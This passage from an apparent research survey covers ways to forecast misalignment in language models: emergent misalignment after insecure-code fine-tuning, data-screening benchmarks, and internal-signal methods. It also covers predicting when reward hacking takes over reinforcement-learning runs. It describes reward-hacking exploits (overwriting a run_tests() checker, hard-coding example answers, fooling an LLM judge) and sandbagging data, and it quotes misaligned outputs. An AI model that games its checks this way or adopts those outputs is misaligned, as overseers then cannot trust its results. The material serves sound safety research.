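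A developer of a frontier model has neither advantage. Researchers have known for years which head comes before induction, but most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. The developer also usually has only one full-size run, with no blocked copies on which to count false alarms. Howe's result shows that this kind of forecasting is possible for a single ability in very small models, but not that it would work for dangerous capabilities.

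### How much two runs differ by chance

Every forecast from a small or earlier run assumes that the next run will not turn out very differently by chance. This assumption mostly holds for average behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues trained parallel runs whose word probabilities had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another from step 80 onwards, even across architectures. The main exception in their seed comparisons was a single checkpoint of one model, late in training. Barez and colleagues cite a larger comparison of seeds with a similar result. Abilities generally emerged at similar stages, but a few runs differed substantially.

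Those few runs matter a lot to an overseer. If one seed in twenty develops a problem, a single pilot run has a 5% chance of revealing it, and ten pilot runs have only a 40% chance. According to Biderman and colleagues, chance can split runs into distinct groups near the point where an ability emerges.

*Forked runs* give a way to find out when chance stops mattering. Researchers restart training several times from one checkpoint, change only the random order of the data, and compare the finished models. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues did this in 2020. Copies that they restarted early could end up in different solutions, with a barrier of high loss between them. Copies restarted later tended to end in solutions joined by a straight path through the space of weights, along which the loss hardly rose. (A path like this does not guarantee that the models work the same way inside.)

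If copies trained further from the same checkpoint end up behaving differently, no measurement of that checkpoint can predict which outcome the real run will reach. The best possible forecast is the share of copies that reach each outcome. Any warning specific to the real run must come from a later checkpoint.

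## Forecasting from the training data before fine-tuning

The developer has the whole dataset before a fine-tuning run starts. A forecast made from it gives the longest possible lead time, and the developer can edit the data to avoid ever training the bad model. The simplest method is to read the examples and judge what a model would learn from them. An experiment from February 2025 showed that this method can fail badly.

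### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of code. All the examples contained security vulnerabilities, and none of the answers warned the user, The Decoder reported in *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, one model replied that AIs are superior to people and that "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also mentions praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

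The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline figure of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Someone who read the 6,000 examples carefully would have correctly predicted that the model would write insecure code, but nothing in the examples mentions enslaving anyone. The control experiments make the broad misalignment even harder to predict. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises these experiments, in which broad misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The teaching examples had the same kind of flaws in the code, but writing them did not deceive the user. Dubiński and colleagues discuss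 the interpretation that the model infers a general character from the narrow data, since an assistant that secretly sabotages its user's code would probably behave badly elsewhere too.

The dataset alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on the insecure code and, separately, on its secure counterpart. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, with 671 and 235 billion weights, met this criterion on both random seeds. Three more models met it on only one seed, and the data could not have been used to predict which one. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). This fits with *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), where alignment fell after insecure-code training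 in all four large models tested.

Emergent misalignment also depends on the pairing of model and data and on the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after fine-tuning on flawed medical data. In the runs that eventually showed broader harm, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed none. A usable forecast therefore has to specify the model and the training recipe as well as the dataset.

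### A benchmark for forecasts from data

*Alignment Forecasting* turns the problem into yes-or-no questions. Each question names a target model M, a fine-tuning dataset D and a failure mode F, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster states

p = P(y = 1 | M, D, F)

where y = 1 means that fine-tuning M on D meaningfully increased F. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

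Ten of the datasets have a narrow flaw. In one, a tutor aggressively maximises whatever measure the student says will decide the grade, such as the number of exclamation marks per paragraph. In another, a coding assistant understates its ability and gives deliberately shallow solutions. The researchers kept only examples that a monitoring model predicted a safety reviewer would let through. Six more datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real fine-tuning collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and some of these datasets have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

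To measure the outcome, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with one misaligned answer in each. In one sycophancy question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies applauds the idea. The model answers every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. Its score is the average share of misaligned choices.

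A failure mode counts as having "emerged" if the rise in this score passes two tests. The rise must be statistically significant when one compares the answers question by question (a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level). With 200 questions, though, a shift of half a percentage point can be significant, and almost any fine-tuning moves the answers a little. The rise must therefore also exceed a floor

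τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shifts that the same model shows after training on the six harmless datasets. The researchers set K separately for each model, so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs held out from the calculation would exceed the floor. If harmless training typically raises a score by 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, only a rise of more than 0.8 points counts.

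The test puts the forecaster in roughly the position of an overseer who has records from older models and must judge a new one. The forecaster learns from the 12 weaker models, and the researchers score it on the five strongest, using nine unseen datasets. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%).

### Four signals and one equation

The researchers' own forecaster computes four numbers and combines them with a simple equation, whereas a language model asked for a probability has to take all the information into account at once.

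The *base rate*, α, is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier training runs. Some failures are common whatever the data.

To produce the *data-corruption read*, γ, an AI auditor searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model reads the report and some of the raw rows, then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the failure mode in question. The forecaster uses the average of five readings.

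*Broad spillover*, B, is the highest of these scores across all the failure modes. It reflects the finding from the insecure-code experiment that data pushing a model strongly towards one kind of misbehaviour tends to produce other kinds as well. B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes a dataset later induced.

*Model susceptibility*, b, is the share of misaligned answers the target model gives before any fine-tuning.

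The combining step is a *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted signals and converts the total into a probability. With each signal expressed in standard deviations from its average, the fitted equation is

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If every signal is average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast reaches 71%.

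The negative weight on γ is an artefact of its correlation with B, and doesn't mean that data aimed squarely at a failure makes that failure less likely. B is the maximum of the γ scores, so the two are highly correlated (0.97), and the negative weight on γ offsets part of the weight on B. When the researchers dropped γ and refitted the equation, the forecasts were just as good.

### How well the forecasts did

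| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals combined by logistic regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Frontier models, told how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Target model forecasting itself | 0.448 |

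The four-signal forecaster had a Brier score of 0.134. Always forecasting the average rate of 22% would score about 0.173. Forecasting each failure mode's own base rate gives 0.153, so about half of the improvement over the average-rate forecast requires no reading of the data.

Pooled scores, however, make the base rate look more useful than it is for screening data. Within a single failure mode, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer choose between two of them. Its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster's is 0.79, and most of that skill comes from the auditor's reading.

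The forecaster is much worse at predicting differences between models. Three of its four signals are the same for every target model, and the fourth has little effect. Yet in the training runs, the model and its interaction with the dataset accounted for more than half of the variation in outcomes, though some of that was noise in the labels. The forecaster in effect rates how hazardous a dataset is in general. That is useful for screening, but it would not have identified which 2 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models would go bad.

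Frontier models did poorly when asked directly. The best of 17, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653, which is below the base rate alone. On a test set rebalanced to contain equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, both close to chance. The models improved a lot when the prompt listed what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data, and most of the gain came from the first such result. This suggests that a developer with a suspicious dataset could instead train one small model on it and see how that model behaves. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked cases well when the researchers gave it the four signals, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score was 0.206.

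Self-forecasting scored 0.448, which is worse than guessing. Its premise is that a model might have privileged knowledge of how its own weights would respond to training. The low score doesn't show that models lack such knowledge, because it may only reflect weak forecasters attempting a hard task. The five target models are weaker than the frontier models in the comparison, and even those could hardly do it. Isolating introspection would require comparing a model's forecasts about itself with an equally capable outsider's forecasts about it.

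The AUROC of 0.801 also depends on which models and datasets are in the test set. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. An overseer with one new model and one new dataset should expect similar variation.

### Using the forecasts to clean the data

A forecast that a dataset is hazardous is more useful if it also helps find the rows responsible. The researchers built a loop that forecasts each failure mode and flags any whose forecast is above its harmless baseline. A classifier then deletes the rows that show a flagged failure mode, and the loop repeats until nothing is flagged.

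On a mixture with known bad rows, the forecasts helped the classifier, but it still missed most of the rows in which a coding assistant underperforms on purpose. It found 21% of them with the forecasts, compared with 2% without the forecasts, or 9% without the forecasts but with a more neutral prompt.

The next test used 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, which had already passed OpenAI's content filter. The loop removed 244 of them. Filtering lowered the misalignment that fine-tuning added on the multiple-choice questions, but an important control gave a mixed result. The researchers also deleted 244 rows at random, and measured the average rise in misaligned answers, in percentage points:

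| Target model | No filtering | 244 rows chosen with forecasts | 244 random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, deleting rows at random worked better than filtering, and the researchers have not tested an explanation for this. Most of the differences are tiny because clean UltraChat contains little to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the rows with sycophantic business advice, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

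The benefit of filtering was unclear in open-ended conversation. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, has one model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with the target while another scores how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Training GPT-4.1 on the unfiltered data raised its concern score by 0.13, and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. The uncertainty interval around the 0.09 increase, adjusted for the clustering of scores by failure mode, ran from −0.20 to 0.40. In conversations of up to 10 turns, filtering showed no advantage.

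### What the forecast should be about

The forecaster learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, and its good scores measure only how well it does that. An overseer cares about how a model behaves in use. If the model's multiple-choice answers don't match that behaviour, predicting them more accurately won't help the overseer.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless chat data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

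The cue itself can be harmless. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the educational code that had served as a safe control in 2025. The model was significantly misaligned when the test prompts included cues from the training prompts.

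If a forecaster predicted that misalignment would not emerge from any of these datasets, the standard test would count the prediction as correct. Forecasts should therefore also cover prompts that resemble the training data. This is feasible before fine-tuning, because anyone who reads the dataset can see which cues to try.

### Forecasts from the model's internals

The four-signal forecaster needs the dataset and query access to the target model. *White-box* methods also use the model's activations or weights, so in practice only the developer can use them unless the model is open.

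The most accurate of these forecasts concern *preference training*, in which each example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one and training makes the chosen kind more likely. There is a theoretical reason to expect predictability here. Let π₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best achievable result is then

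π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers contributes to the reward r, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, often with a recognisable meaning. They ran it on the Dolci preference data and grouped related features. They predicted that groups more active in the chosen answers would become more active in the model's own answers after training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because a typical kind made up only about 0.1% of the data.

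The method also showed that some of the chosen answers complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that training on the data would weaken the model's safeguards. On standard tests of harmful requests, the safeguards did weaken, both in that model and in others of up to 70 billion parameters. The prompt-specific analysis identified stranger habits, such as flattering users who propose speculative physics, and these also increased after training.

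The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the task is easier than forecasting emergent misalignment. Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes in features on prompts from the same dataset, and the chosen answers contained the behaviour they warned of. The R² also measures how well the predicted shifts correspond to the actual ones, so an overseer can't infer from it how often the model will give harmful answers in use.

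Some datasets show no visible trace of what a model will learn from them. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a preference from data that never mentions it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast this from activations alone. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations at the last token of each, layer by layer. While the model answered test questions, they added this average, h, to its normal activations a:

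ã = a + c·h

The constant c sets the strength. The forecast is the rate at which the altered model shows the behaviour, with no training involved. On Qwen3-14B, the rates at which the model named each favourite were:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
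| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is too low by a factor of 4.5, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also pushed the New York rate below 1%, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop. The harmless-training floor in *Alignment Forecasting* is meant to catch this kind of drift. Even a rough signal is an advance, because keyword searches and a language model reading the data found nothing in any of the four sets.

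Wang and colleagues used the method to forecast the rate of unsafe answers after training on four datasets, including the secure and insecure code. It barely beat predicting no change, with an average error of 4.0 percentage points compared with 4.2. They also took the best result over a range of values of c instead of fixing one beforehand, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than an overseer could expect. For Qwen3-14B, the procedure took about 450 seconds of computing time, while the fine-tuning runs it was meant to replace took 1,700 to 2,500. At that scale, a developer would do better to run the fine-tuning and test the model. Saving time could matter more for large datasets, since as few as four examples gave the right direction for Reagan.

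### Tracing harm through gradients

A third kind of internal evidence is the *gradient*, the direction in which training on an example would push the weights. Let L(x) be the loss on a training example x and L(z) the loss on a harmful answer z. One small training step on x, with learning rate η, changes the loss on z by approximately

ΔL(z) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, the loss on z falls, and the harmful answer becomes more likely. An example can score high even if it looks nothing like z.

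In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied this to the insecure-code data. They collected harmful answers from models already misaligned by that data, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a misaligned Qwen model.

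A forecast has to use the model as it exists before fine-tuning. In the original models, the same calculation gave 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, close to guessing. It also relied on harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, which would not exist yet. For emergent misalignment, gradient similarity can help trace harm back to the data after it has happened, but it has not provided a forecast.

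It worked better beforehand on a more familiar harm. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a fine-tuning collection of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% with gradients most similar to those of unsafe answers in a public dataset. They computed the gradients with a small model that had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3, then trained three other models on what was left. The table gives the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request:

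| Model | All the data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |

Having the judge read each example for unsafe content hardly helped, which is further evidence against taking training data at face value. Deleting more data did not give better results, and the rate for Llama was back up to 39.0% when 40% of the data was removed. This result probably differs from the insecure-code result because the overseer here knows what the harm looks like and can supply examples of it. However, the method only ranks examples. It doesn't give a probability that the finished model will misbehave, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

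### Larger datasets, unnamed failures and other kinds of training

The results in *Alignment Forecasting* come from datasets of 1,000 examples, so an auditor that samples 200 examples from one sees a fifth of the data. In a collection the size of Tulu 3, the same sample is about 0.02% of the data. If one row in a thousand is flawed, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no flawed rows. The auditor can also search for specific words, but it has to know which words to look for.

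Someone must also name each failure mode beforehand. Without base rates, the forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.655. These rates come from past runs in which researchers measured the failure, so a new kind of failure has none. The broad-spillover score might serve as a general alarm, since it measures the strongest bad tendency in the data whatever the question. The researchers suggest testing this by hiding some failure modes from the forecaster during training, but have not yet done so. The score would still cover only tendencies that somebody had thought to ask the reader model about.

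All the benchmark's runs used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so there is no complete dataset to read beforehand.

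## Forecasting when reward hacking will take over a training run

Before a reinforcement learning run starts, an overseer has the tasks, the scorer and the starting model, and can sample the model's attempts. If a few of those attempts exploit a flaw in the scorer, training will probably make the exploit more common. The overseer wants to know whether the exploit will take over within the planned run and, if so, at which step.

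### Why a rare exploit grows

Most of the runs discussed here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The calculation uses only the reward, so a cheat that earns the same reward as an honest solution is reinforced just as strongly.

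GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. If 2% of attempts exploit a flaw, the probability of at least one exploit among n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n. That is about 28% for 16 attempts, 48% for 32 and 73% for 64.

The strength of the reinforcement depends on the rest of the group. If a share q of the attempts earn the full reward and the others earn nothing, each successful attempt has an advantage of

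√((1 − q) / q)

A single successful exploit among 15 failures has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If seven of the other attempts solve the task honestly, half the group earns the reward and the exploit's advantage falls to 1. Exploits are therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet solve. Once every attempt in a group hacks successfully, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and hacking stops growing.

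*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO converges to a higher probability of earning the reward than the starting model had. The theorem applies to both honest solutions and exploits, and an overseer can't use it to predict which will dominate or how soon.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly reward hacking takes over in a deliberately simple case. The company asked a model with 1 billion weights for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, which was different in each run.

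| Secretly rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer to take over, but even the rarest eventually did. The lowest starting rates are rough estimates because they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

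### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, turn this process into a forecast. They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts hack. If H(t) is the share of hacking attempts at step t, the onset is

t₅₀ = min{t : H(t) ≥ 0.5}

A training run's recipe includes the starting model, the tasks and their order, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate. Two runs with the same recipe can start reward hacking at quite different times, because one may happen to sample an exploit early that does not appear in the other until much later. SimHack therefore forecasts a distribution of onset times.

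Instead of running a language model, SimHack stores the probabilities that an attempt at each task will be correct, hacking or something else. The starting values come from sampling the real model before training. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the tasks that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from their probabilities. With 16 attempts at a task, a draw might give 3 correct, 1 hacking and 12 other.

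It then updates the probabilities. If S is the table of probabilities for all tasks and B the batch of outcomes just drawn, the rule is

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The multiplicative term α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a task already has. The additive term β introduces new ones, so a hack on one task can raise the chance of hacking on another.

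In practice the simulator applies the rule on a logarithmic scale. It keeps the starting log-odds of each behaviour fixed and tracks a shift Δ away from them:

Δ(t+1) = (1 + ηA)Δ(t) + ηb

Here η is the learning rate, and A and b play the roles of α and β. SimHack computes both from the batch, weighting each outcome by its advantage. (The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.)

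Suppose that at the start of training, 1% of attempts at a task are hacks, 20% are correct and 79% are neither. If ηA and ηb both stay at 0.1 and only the hacking tendency shifts, the hacking rate reaches about 5% after 10 steps, 20% after 15 and 76% after 20. In the simulator, A and b change with every batch, but this example shows how a hacking rate can look harmless at first and then climb steeply.

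Deng and colleagues fit the unknown numbers in A and b to a few real *reference runs*, choosing the values that make the behaviour observed at each step most probable. They then keep these values fixed and simulate a new recipe 100 times.

### How well the forecasts did

The data came from 325 training runs with 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Most runs had a loophole called Overwrite. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(), and a model that writes its own run_tests() can make any program pass. In the other loophole, Lazy, a program earns the full reward if it passes the few examples printed in the problem, so the model can hard-code those answers.

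For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe, and forecast eight recipes for the larger one. Each target recipe had ten real runs. They repeatedly split these at random into five runs to predict and five to serve as a rival forecast. The table gives the error in the median onset as a share of the true value:

| Target recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
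|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random task order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random task order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

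A simulator can predict a training run better than other real runs can, partly because each real run provides only one onset, and the median of five onsets is noisy. SimHack learns from every step of its ten reference runs, and its 100 simulations make the median of its forecast quite stable.

The design of the test also favours SimHack. When one half of the ten runs has late onsets, the other half has early ones, so the halves differ from each other by more than either differs from the typical onset. If the test used means, the gap between the halves would be exactly twice the gap between either half and the mean of all ten. A forecaster that always predicted the typical onset would therefore have about half the rival's error, and SimHack's error is 48% of the rival's. The result is good evidence that SimHack predicted roughly the right onset for these recipes, but it doesn't show that simulation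 is more informative than a large number of real runs would be.

The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run reached 50%, since Deng and colleagues record the onset of such runs as the last step. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The comparison also lacks a trivial baseline, such as guessing the reference runs' median onset for every recipe.

Early onsets matter most to an overseer, and SimHack had almost no advantage over the five real runs in forecasting them. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, penalising forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. The average loss was 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for the five real runs. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three.

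The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, which take 49 GPU-hours each. That total excludes sampling the starting model, which used 1,024 attempts on each of 992 problems, or about a million in all. A typical run of the larger model makes about 50,000 attempts. The sampling needs to be done only once for each starting model, so SimHack saves the most compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes.

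### What the starting rate leaves out

A simpler forecast would use only how often the model hacks before training. Deng and colleagues found that this rate does not determine the onset. In one of their comparisons, the model that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach 50%. However, the starting rate is informative when the model and task stay the same, as in the forest stories, where Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word.

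Prime Intellect's other experiments also show why it isn't enough: an honest way to earn more reward competes with the exploit. The company kept the same secret word ("silver") and the same prompts but changed how it scored the visible task, which was to write short texts under rules such as "no commas". The word took over in 38 steps when a text had to satisfy every rule to earn any credit, which the model could almost never do. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for each of seven rules and could keep improving.

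The starting rate also doesn't account for how often the exploit succeeds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a second language model as the judge. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{". For 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting model produced each one and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates by the 256 attempts in each step to get each pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewards it earns per step.

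In one run, the model began 2.13% of the time with an empty boast that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3. A vague appeal to theorems fooled the judge more often (90%), but the model produced it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4, and the boast took hold first.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. Before training ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions. They named the right pattern in nine, and in all nine the onset fell inside the predicted window. The windows were wide, though. For the boast, the forecast onset was step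 82, with a window from step 44 to step 153, and the actual onset was step 60.

In the tenth run, the judge accepted the predicted winner 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's answers overall. The pattern therefore had almost no average advantage, and it never grew. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because the judge accepted few other answers there, which gave the pattern a larger advantage.

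These experiments are artificial in an important way, because Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on planted exploits. Before fine-tuning, the model produced any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and no exploit took hold in the runs without planted examples.

It is also unclear how to extrapolate to exploits that are very rare at the start. Prime Intellect found that, for words with a starting rate above about 1%, each doubling of that rate brought onset forward by 3 to 5 steps. Lyu and colleagues found that onset was inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling exposure halved the number of steps before onset. Suppose an exploit with a starting rate of 1% takes over at step 60. For an exploit a hundred times rarer, the first rule predicts onset near step 87 and the second predicts step 6,000. Prime Intellect's rule does not hold below 1%, and its three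 rarest words fit neither rule well. An overseer who finds no exploit in 10,000 attempts therefore doesn't know which rule, if either, to use.

### Choosing a recipe by its forecast

If the forecasts rank recipes correctly, a developer can simulate many and train only with a promising one. Deng and colleagues tried this with task order. They designed orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained real models with them. They compared these with a random order and three simple rules, which put hack-prone tasks first, hack-prone tasks last or easy tasks first.

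With the four selected orders, the model trained 96.6% longer on average before hacking dominated than with the four standard ones. The share of honest, correct solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the forecast and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the simulator, because the comparison group includes orders that make hacking start earlier, and Deng and colleagues did not train models on the designs that SimHack rejected. The hand-made designs might have delayed hacking longer than the standard orders even without any selection.

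Developers often train on easy tasks first, but in these experiments that order led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard tasks for late in training, when correct attempts are scarce and offer little competition to an exploit. Using more attempts per task also tended to make hacking start earlier, in line with the arithmetic for the 2% exploit.

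SimHack can also rank individual tasks by its fitted additive term, which estimates how much hacking on one task raises the chance of hacking on others. In the Lazy runs, the top-ranked task was a grid-colouring problem for which the model had hard-coded three example answers and returned zero for everything else. This kind of hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated.

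### How much repeated runs differ

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, mainly study ways to penalise hacking, but their runs without a penalty show that chance can affect whether a model ends up hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times per setting on programming problems with the same run_tests() loophole, changing only the random seed. On hard problems, all ten runs ended up hacking. On an easier set, only six did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

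When Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rates hardly changed, so the four clean runs were not just slow to start hacking. A forecast for a training recipe like this should include the probability that hacking never takes over, because a single predicted onset would be misleading.

A few pilot runs could mislead a developer. Even if reward hacking occurs in 60% of runs, there is a 16% chance that it occurs in neither of two pilots.

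### Limits of the forecast

SimHack forecasts only the hacking that its detector catches. If the detector misses an exploit, the simulator counts it as correct or other behaviour and learns the wrong dynamics. For example, the Lazy detector flags a program only if it passes every printed example and fails every hidden test, so hard-coded answers that pass even one hidden test count as "other". The simulator also has no category for exploits that nobody has thought of.

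The tasks must also come from the same pool as in the reference runs, because SimHack learns separate numbers for each task and has none for new tasks. It can reorder a known set of tasks but can't yet assess a new environment, where an overseer would have the least experience.

The 50% threshold is late for a safety decision. At a hacking rate of 10%, about 26 of the 256 attempts in each step are already hacks, and GRPO reinforces those that succeed. Other researchers use different definitions. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct solutions, which can happen well below 50%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the onset where shortcuts appear in high-scoring answers and the training reward diverges from a cleaner measure of quality. An overseer could use SimHack's simulated curves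 to predict the step at which hacking reaches 5%, but Deng and colleagues report accuracy only for 50%. An earlier threshold may be harder to forecast because it depends more on when the first few exploits happen to appear.

Both models are small and answered without a chain of thought. SimHack's success in going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is encouraging, but a frontier model could find exploits that don't appear in any reference run.

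### Warnings after training has begun

During a training run, the overseer can update the forecast using the run's checkpoints. The current hacking rate is one signal, but it can stay low until shortly before hacking takes over. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier signal by questioning the model. Their main results come from a 14-billion-parameter model they trained on programming tasks with three known loopholes.

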